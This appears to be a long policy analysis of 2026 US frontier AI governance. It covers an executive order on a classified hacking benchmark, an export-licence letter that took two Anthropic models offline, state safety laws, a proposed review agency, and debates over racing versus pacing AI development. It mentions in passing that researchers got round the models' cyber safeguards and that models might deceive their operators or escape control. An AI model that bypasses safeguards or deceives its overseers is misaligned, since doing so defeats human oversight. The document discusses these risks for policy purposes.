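The order Trump signed was much milder than drug approval. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to create a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted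 partners", whom the government helps to choose. The public would get the model after these partners do, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Just Security, the drafters added that provision to the final text.

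The order doesn't name CAISI, the NIST office with the testing agreements, and it gives NIST's director only a consulting role. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian one significant, because the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria and developers may not know in advance whether their models meet them. Some secrecy makes sense, since a published hacking benchmark might show adversaries which abilities to build. The NSA also knows much more about cyberattacks than a standards agency does.

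A more serious limitation is that the benchmark covers only hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model even if it could help someone make a pathogen or was unusually good at deceiving its operators, a danger that Saeri and colleagues' panel ranked high. CAISI can still test for these abilities under its own agreements, but they don't trigger the new process.

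### The licence requirement of June 12

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a particular company that it now needs an export licence. The letter covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

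The reported concern was that researchers had found a way round the safeguards on the models' cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details.

The letter did not bar Anthropic from serving Americans, but the company said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice. Checking where customers were connecting from would not have been enough, because the requirement applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Late that night, Kahn (2026) reported, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

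The government relaxed the requirement in two stages. On June 26, a second letter let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, this covered roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5, the model the general public had been using, stayed offline. On June 30, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Rasser says public access to Fable 5 returned the same day, but Anthropic said in the announcement reproduced by Willison (2026) that it would begin restoring access the next day.

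### Is using a model an export?

Sending a controlled chip to Shanghai is an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is also treated as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The Commerce Department's case depends heavily on whether letting a foreigner use a model on Anthropic's servers releases the model's technology.

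Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a considerable stretch to call such access an export. A customer sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. In 2016, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress has been considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the bureau lacks that power.

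Commerce's most promising reply is that access does give away some of the technology, because it makes distillation possible. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. With a lot of work, an expert can reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It would therefore be odd to treat the mere possibility of distillation more strictly.

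The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another possibility, that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to make a controlled item. Answers reach the user, so this theory avoids the argument about release. But the letter required a licence for the models themselves and didn't identify any controlled items that their answers might help to make.

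The department also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another concerning military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second is a strange basis for restricting every foreigner in the world. Commerce's legal case was probably strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since the weights are much more clearly technology, and it was weakest for ordinary customers, who were by far the larger group.

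One of those customers, Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the letter exceeded any power Congress had granted. It relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. That doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision striking down the administration's emergency tariffs. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The case therefore ended without settling whether hosted access is an export, and Commerce could make the same claim again.

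The chip rule of November 2026 avoids much of this difficulty. It also addresses foreigners' remote use of American technology, but the licence applies to the company that supplies the data centre with chips, which are physical goods that cross borders.

### An approval process nobody can read

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it launched the model on June 26 to only about 20 government-approved organisations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration approved a broad release on July 8, and OpenAI launched the model the next day. Later that month, Google said it too had given the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

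The framework meant to make this process regular was due by August 1. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials said they had met the deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The order requires the hacking benchmark to be classified, but it doesn't classify the framework. A White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies joined a meeting about the framework on August 4. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

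CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unreleased on September 10, and it remained unreleased in mid-October. Outsiders know what the order told officials to include, including rules on confidentiality and on protecting the developer's intellectual property, but not what the framework contains or how closely anyone has followed it.

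Secrecy is likely to help the companies that have seen the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that these are mostly large companies, that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. A start-up training its first large model can't tell whether to plan for a month of government access. A security company chosen as a trusted partner can also use a month's early access to a powerful model to win customers from its rivals. One fellow in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) proposes publishing the criteria for choosing partners and adding an independent assessment of models.

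The framework excludes open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in the article, said that a voluntary arrangement was never going to be the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. He is right about China, but the exemption also covers American developers, who can't recall an open model after releasing it.

### How close this comes to licensing

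Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework is voluntary in name only. In his view, the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did, because the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Ropes & Gray had warned in June that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become expected practice.

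The letter to Anthropic resembled a licence because it required government permission, and in practice nobody could use Fable 5 without it. Unlike a licensing system, it applied to one company, came after release, gave no criteria for approval and ended within three weeks. The GPT-5.6 launch is harder to classify, because OpenAI agreed to a request it had no evident legal duty to accept. Conner thinks OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic, which seems likely. But Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of a similar letter can't fully explain its cooperation.

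Conner also calls the letter a stark contradiction of the June 2 order. The letter contradicted the administration's stated policy, but probably not the order's text. The order's section ruling out licensing limits only what that section itself authorises, and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers. The promise not to create a licensing system therefore did not protect developers from an export letter.

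The main lesson of the case is that a government that rejects licensing in principle can impose something close to it overnight if it is alarmed enough, using a law written for a different purpose. The debate among companies and safety advocates over whether the United States should have the power to stop a model is partly about something the government has already done. It remains open whether officials should use that power under rules made in advance.

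One case isn't enough to conclude much else. Nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether the safeguards were weak enough to justify the shutdown or whether it prevented an attack. Forlini reports that officials worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned, which may have been an improvement. Even Conner concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

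Anthropic's relations with the administration were also unusually bad. In March, the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on how the military could use its models, and a senior Pentagon official had publicly called its chief executive a liar. A company on better terms with the administration might have received an informal request instead of an order. OpenAI did receive a request, but its model had not yet gone on sale, so the comparison doesn't show that politics explains the different treatment.

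### Rasser's review agency

Rasser thinks the United States could only do nothing or cut off two models worldwide in June. He wants Congress to create an independent agency, with CAISI as its technical core, and give it legal powers designed for AI. The agency would review frontier models for 30 days before release, and outside experts would validate the results. If someone reported an acute danger in a model already on sale, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to follow with a written decision within 30 days, which companies could challenge in court.

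Its response would depend on the danger:

- for a narrow way round the safeguards, a patch and monitoring
- for a moderate increase in the risk of misuse, conditions on release, narrower access and more detailed logs
- for a dangerous ability behind safeguards that people can bypass, temporary restrictions until the developer fixes them
- for an acute threat to national security, an emergency order and a classified review

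Under this scheme, the June report might have led to a patch or temporary restrictions, depending on what the reviewers found. Three days is very little time to examine a frontier model, but Rasser points out that the agency would be checking one specific claim about a model it had already tested. A reviewer who knows how the model normally behaves could test whether the reported trick works.

He calls the review a mandatory gate. Unlike licensing, it requires the government to justify any restriction with a validated finding, and an order lapses if the agency misses its deadline. The deadline protects developers from an agency that stalls, but it also makes the agency's power depend on having enough staff.

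The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds the same weakness in a separate proposal. Under that proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model but couldn't block one, and a developer could release its model if CAISI didn't finish in time. CAISI has only about 30 staff. If 24 of them could carry out reviews and each review took six people 30 days, CAISI could complete around 48 reviews a year, but only four at a time. If six companies submitted models in the same week, two would reach the public without a finished review. Such a week is plausible because developers tend to respond to one another's launches with their own.

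Funding is therefore central to the proposal. According to Rasser, CAISI has received about $30 million in total since 2024 and spends roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart does. He cites an Institute for Progress estimate that an adequately equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year. That is small compared with the cost of training and running frontier models, but Congress would need to keep funding CAISI every year, because the agency can be ignored when it is busy.

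Critics object that companies would come to steer the agency meant to oversee them, a problem known as capture. Rasser answers that what happened in June was already capture. By his account, Amazon's researchers reportedly found the problem, its chief executive took it to the treasury secretary, and officials acted on a competitor's private claim without an independent check. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, so its motives are less obvious than the word "competitor" suggests. But Rasser's point about the process still holds, because nobody published evidence that would let outsiders judge the claim.

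He goes too far in saying that a statutory agency's risk of capture is strictly lower than that of improvised intervention. A badly distorted improvised intervention might affect only one company for a few weeks, but a captured agency would influence every release for years, perhaps by setting testing requirements that only the largest companies could afford. His safeguards would make capture harder without ruling it out. They include fixed and staggered terms for the agency's leaders, limits on moving between the agency and industry, several competing outside evaluators, public money instead of industry fees, and an expiry date unless Congress renews the agency.

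Many people in the safety community think CAISI is too exposed to politics to be a credible regulator. Its priorities have changed with the administration, and the commerce secretary can replace its leaders. Rasser agrees, and says this is why it needs protection in law. Conner says that without public rules, an administration could, for example, secretly name its own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other party. Requiring written findings would make that harder, but a determined president could still put loyalists in charge as terms expired.

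The proposal has support from people with different interests. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Brookings argues that export directives should have to meet the same standards as the rest of AI regulation. Anthropic said after the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Large developers can cope with such a process more easily than start-ups, so Anthropic's support is weak evidence of how much it would burden smaller companies.

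Rasser wants the agency mainly to help the US compete with China. He thinks sudden shutdowns push foreign customers towards cheaper Chinese models that may be nearly as good, whereas a respected American review would be a selling point. He also hopes allies will recognise American reviews instead of creating their own. Classified benchmarks would make that difficult, because a government can't easily rely on a test it isn't allowed to see.

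### State laws and their thresholds

States have passed weaker but broader rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires published frameworks, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, goes further and is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

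These state laws match the experts' preferences better than anything the federal government has done. Uuk and colleagues' respondents rated third-party audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection highly, and the laws apply whether or not a model is good at hacking. None of the three states requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, which may be one reason the laws passed.

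The laws' effect will depend on details that surveys mostly skipped. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with a lax framework could pass easily. Incident reporting depends on which incidents count as critical. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there is still no settled definition of a reportable one. A newly discovered way around a model's safeguards might not count if nobody had yet used it to cause harm. New York's deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, as long as Rasser's entire emergency review.

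Lawmakers also have to decide which developers to cover. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the level at which President Biden's now-revoked executive order required developers to report to the government. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so a model with 500 billion weights reaches that threshold after about 33 trillion tokens. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. GPT-4, trained with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, exceeds that threshold but is well under California's.

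Developers can work out in advance whether a law with a compute threshold applies to them, which they can't do with the NSA's classified benchmark. But compute thresholds can miss a smaller model that gained much of its ability through distillation. California and New York also reserve their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This exempts small firms from those duties, including any well-funded start-up that builds a dangerous model before it has any revenue.

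California defines catastrophe far more broadly than the surveys do. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, a threshold far below the one Saeri and colleagues used. A low threshold makes sense for a reporting law, since the purpose is to learn from smaller disasters before a larger one happens. The same threshold would be harder to defend as grounds for refusing a licence, because many useful technologies carry some risk of killing 50 people.

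Congress may override some of these rules. In June, Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan discussion draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily displace certain state AI laws. Companies would welcome a single standard, and three states have little reason to set different reporting deadlines. But if Congress replaced the state duties with voluntary testing alone, Illinois's audit requirement could end before any audit took place.

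## Racing ahead or slowing down

Licensing and review affect how companies release models, but they don't settle how quickly the United States should develop new ones. Some security authors want the country to reach AGI before China does. Many catastrophic-risk experts want developers to slow down until they know how to control what they build. Since the summer of 2026, people in both groups have also supported pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development, usually on stated conditions and without stopping it.

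### Four proposals

The best-known call to race comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The first recommendation in its 2024 annual report was a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which the commission defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Congress would fund long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the project's supplies the highest priority rating. The recommendation does not cover how anyone would control AGI.

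*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also approaches AI as a matter of security strategy, but argues that a bid for AI dominance would provoke rivals into attacking it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks. Eric Schmidt chaired the 2021 national security commission, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. Their strategy has three parts. Deterrence would restrain the major powers. Nonproliferation would keep chips, model weights and dangerous assistance away from terrorists and small rogue states. Competitiveness would put AI to use in the economy and the armed forces, and move more chipmaking to the United States in case of a crisis over Taiwan. They dismiss voluntary pauses by industry because they think governments would still see AI as a route to military dominance.

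In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but developers continued. Its statement of October 22, 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. More than 800 prominent people initially signed, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The ban would not apply to weaker AI, but the statement doesn't specify who would enforce it or how to tell when a project violates it.

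On July 28, 2026, a week after the Hugging Face breach came to light, employees of the frontier companies published a more modest request, which Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that their companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

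More than 1,300 people had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter by August 4, when New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Dean Ball, who helped draft the AI Action Plan and now works at OpenAI, also signed. He said he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for it would be negligent.

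Mowshowitz quotes a rough early count in which about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed. Most employees did not sign, though that doesn't mean they disagreed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories also want different things. One OpenAI researcher thought the world might soon need a slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague wrote that he opposed stopping. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the many signatories he had talked to did not want a pause.

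Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, thought the letter far too soft. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation or more than a 90 percent chance, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately.

### The two arguments

The argument for racing goes roughly like this:

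1. Somebody will build AGI soon, whatever the United States does.
2. The country that builds it first will gain a large and lasting advantage.
3. China would use that advantage against the United States and its allies.
4. American developers can get there first and can control what they build.
5. Therefore, the United States should go as fast as it can.

The argument for restraint starts from the control problem:

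1. Nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent AI.
2. If anyone loses control of one, every country suffers, whoever built it.
3. With more time, researchers could greatly reduce the danger.
4. The United States can take that time without handing victory to a rival, because its lead is long enough or because rivals will slow down too.
5. Therefore, developers should slow down or stop until they can control what they build.

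A person can accept much of the case for racing ahead and much of the case for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but also that developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely. He rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. The main disputes are about how decisive a lead would be, how likely loss of control is, whether rivals would slow down too, and whether anyone could verify that they had.

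How decisive a lead is depends mostly on whether AI speeds up its own development. If both countries progress at a constant rate, an eight-month lead stays at eight months. But suppose automated research triples the leader's speed, and the follower takes eight months to reach the point where that happened. By then the leader will have made 24 months' worth of progress at the old speed, which could be decisive, especially in cyberattacks or weapons design. The same acceleration makes people fear loss of control, since researchers would have only eight months to understand 24 months' worth of new models. Someone who expects little acceleration should therefore worry less about both losing the race and losing control.

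The other disputes interact, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that racing carries a 20 percent chance of losing control and a 10 percent chance that China wins, and that slowing down alone changes those chances to 10 percent and 40 percent. If the two are treated as separate disasters, slowing down cuts the risk of losing control by 10 points and raises the risk of China winning by 30, so it is worthwhile only if losing control is more than three times as bad as China winning. If China slows down too, its chance of winning might rise only to 15 percent. Slowing down would then be worthwhile if losing control were more than half as bad as China winning.

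Hardly anyone thinks a Chinese victory would be twice as bad as human extinction, but some might think it worse than a loss of control that people eventually contained. Whether to slow down therefore depends partly on which kind of loss of control one expects. Someone who expects it to be irreversible could favour slowing down even if China does not, while someone who expects a series of damaging but contained accidents has much more reason to insist that China slow down too.

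Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so an agreement to slow down needs enforcement. But if the winner would probably lose control of what it built, each side would rather slow down, provided it could see that the other had done so. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Cooperation then depends more on trustworthy information than on punishment, but it also requires both sides to take the danger seriously. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated would still prefer to race whatever the other side does.

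### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues don't rely on trust or on a treaty. They call their mechanism Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would destroy it in return. It works as follows:

1. A state begins a project that could give it AI far stronger than anyone else's.
2. A rival finds out through espionage.
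3. The rival feels threatened whether the project succeeds or fails. Success could leave it at the first state's mercy, and failure could release an AI that nobody controls.
4. The rival threatens sabotage, from covert operations that spoil training runs to physical attacks on data centres.
5. The first state expects to lose its investment, so it holds back.

They argue that the AI superpowers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend agreed escalation ladders (sequences of responses that each side understands in advance), data centres far from cities, and enough transparency for rivals to see what a data centre is doing. If they are right, the commission's Manhattan Project would defeat itself, because a rival would try to sabotage a huge national programme that openly aimed to get AGI first.

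One weakness of MAIM is that sabotage is much less certain than nuclear retaliation. Suppose a rival has a 60 percent chance of detecting a secret project in time and a 70 percent chance of stopping it once detected. The project then has a 58 percent chance of going ahead (1 − 0.6 × 0.7), and a determined government might accept those odds. Defenders of MAIM can reply that a saboteur can try again, and that Gladstone's team found a way to disable a $2 billion data centre for at most $30,000. But even if sabotage always worked, this project would have a 40 percent chance of going ahead because the rival hadn't detected it in time. Detection may also get harder if progress comes increasingly from better algorithms, which don't show up in satellite photographs.

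It is also unclear what would count as a destabilising project. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a training run for a better office assistant may look the same from outside as one for a superweapon. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that defining thresholds is a hard problem with no purely technical solution. An escalation ladder helps because a rival can start with a warning or a minor disruption, but it doesn't help much if several companies improve their models every few weeks and no single step looks worth a confrontation. American companies have openly said they aim to automate AI research and have continued to pursue that goal, which suggests the threat of sabotage isn't deterring them yet.

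Sabotage could also start a war. Covert attacks are easier to deny, but the victim may blame the wrong country. Panda describes a similar danger, in which a third party provokes two nuclear powers. Putting data centres in remote places would save lives in a physical attack, but it might make such an attack more tempting.

Finally, MAIM requires each side to remain vulnerable to sabotage, which good security makes harder. A fully disconnected network built to SL5 would keep out thieves and many saboteurs. Hendrycks and colleagues want weights safe from terrorists, and a data centre could in principle be secure against criminals but not against a major power. It would be hard to persuade Congress to leave data centres exposed to a major power deliberately. MAIM is more convincing as an explanation of why an open bid for dominance is dangerous than as a system for keeping the peace for long.

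### Six weeks out of six months

A developer that wants to slow down by itself can use part of its lead to do so. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival would lose about 23 percent of its lead by stopping work for six weeks. If it were only three months ahead, it would lose 46 percent. If every American frontier developer stopped for six weeks, the United States would lose about 17 percent of an eight-month lead over China.

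Anthropic has tried something similar. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention can keep up. On November 30, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

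*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a very different figure from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and favours a much longer slowdown. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

The two figures measure different things. The budget calculation assumes that all progress stops for six weeks, but Anthropic delayed one training run while its other research continued. If the new model would have made that research 6 percent faster, getting it 42 days late sets that research back by 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days. (This is an illustration, not the group's own calculation.) The new model might still reach customers six weeks late, a real commercial sacrifice, even though the company's research has hardly slowed.

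A fair comparison takes the downside and the benefit of a delay from the same calculation. If the delay moves dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, it also uses up only two or three days of Anthropic's lead in reaching them. A company that wants to gain six weeks for safety has to give up something close to six weeks of research. The estimate leaves out any benefit from using the time well. If Anthropic secures its weights before it trains a more dangerous model, the model will be harder to steal even if it arrives only slightly later.

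Anthropic also announced that it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects these waits to matter more than the delay, because they would apply to every new model.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
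|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges, and the figures for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the delay is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Both sets of estimates come from one model, so their similarity is not independent confirmation.

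Critics who favour restraint consider Anthropic's slowdown too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post replies that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That could matter more than the delay, but it is harder for outsiders to measure.

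Rivalry limits how far any company will slow down alone. OpenAI did pause training after the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios, and Sam Altman later said that the world may have to pace AI development. In September, the lead sponsors of what they call the three strongest state AI safety laws urged the labs to coordinate. Their statement, posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), says coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Later that month, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's terms. These could help outsiders see whether a company had slowed down, but they don't require any company to slow down.

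### What to slow down

Supporters of pacing disagree about what it means. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it by when AI above a given level of capability arrives, so pacing works only if it delays that date. The Institute for Progress defines it by how companies use their resources, and says that a paced frontier might still advance much faster than it does today. A government could therefore meet the Institute's definition without causing any delay, which the AI Futures Project would not count as pacing.

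The most familiar design makes progress conditional on safety. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would have a developer pause whenever its model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, and have other developers pause related work. A newer version requires developers to make a safety case, and halts development if it doesn't convince independent auditors.

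Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and might approve dangerous work. He also thinks this kind of pacing could begin too late. The argument for conditions is that they avoid giving up useful AI before there is evidence of danger. They also have more support among specialists. In the expert surveys, pausing when safeguards are inadequate did fairly well, while avoiding jumps in capability came second to last.

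Other designs limit something easier to measure. The AI Futures Project prefers caps on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model, so developers would agree not to go below a set level until they could understand and monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that this would help but that developers could game it. For example, a model trained never to use the letter Z would predict ordinary text worse but could still be extremely capable. Pachocki warns that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining.

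### Checking that a rival has slowed down

Within the United States, courts and regulators could probably enforce a limit without any new technology. Checking on another country is much harder. Governments could send large teams of inspectors or shut data centres down, but few would accept either. Gladstone's 2024 plan proposed an international agency to verify compliance, and IFP's report describes the tools that such an agency would need:

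- meters that infer from a data centre's power use and similar signals what kind of work it is doing
- security features in chips that confirm how their owner is using them
- spot checks that re-run a small sample of a data centre's work to see whether it matches what the owner declared
- trusted AI inspectors that examine secret material, report only whether the owner broke the agreement, and then have their memory wiped

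Spot checks work best against large projects, which are the ones that matter most. If inspectors re-run a random 5 percent of jobs, they have only a 5 percent chance of catching a single forbidden one. But if cheating takes 50 jobs, their chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. Spot checks are no use against a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Intelligence agencies would have to find those, using satellites, informants and records of chip sales. Their job gets harder as training becomes more efficient. IFP notes that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability may be shrinking at least tenfold a year, so a hidden cluster that is ten times too small today could be big enough in a year.

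None of these tools is ready, and by optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them. IFP warns that without better verification, pacing could in practice mean pausing, because it is easier for inspectors to check that a data centre is off than to check what it is computing.

Researchers can start work on verification before governments agree on anything, as they did in nuclear arms control. The Pentagon's research agency began Project Vela, its programme for detecting nuclear explosions, in 1959, four years before the treaty it helped to verify. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a training run produces no seismic signal like that of a nuclear test.

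### Chinese views

Public Chinese positions support parts of the argument for restraint, but not the call for an American lead that usually accompanies it. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government said that AI should always remain under human control, and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. In March 2024, Chinese scientists including the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Andrew Yao met Western colleagues in Beijing and signed a statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The employees' letter of 2026 is about much the same danger.

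Chinese companies can be as ambitious as American ones. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and the final goal was superintelligence. The scientists' statement is therefore evidence that the worry exists in China, but not that it guides what companies do.

Some Chinese commentators also distrust American talk of safety. An analysis on Fudan University's website describes Anthropic's limits on military use as part of a "carefully constructed protective layer" around its close ties with the American military. Amodei's own plan could easily look to Beijing like a request that China agree to stay behind. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and says that authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first.

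Being behind in the race gives China reasons both to accept and to reject a mutual slowdown. It has less chance of winning, so it would give up less by agreeing, but an agreement that froze current capabilities would also keep it behind. Verification would be awkward too, because inspectors who counted the chips in Chinese data centres would find the smuggled ones. An agreement might have to include some kind of amnesty for the smuggling, which Congress would dislike.

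The September 2026 agreement on an AI safety channel shows that the American and Chinese governments will talk. Amodei has praised the White House for the plan to set up a hotline for reporting incidents. But a hotline doesn't require either country to slow down, so it is weak evidence that China would reciprocate a pause. Lifland wants a more direct test. He would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing, and try to slow China down. That fallback is close to what Gladstone recommended in 2025. The test would give up part of the American lead, and China might keep negotiating while it caught up.

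### The Institute for Progress's plan

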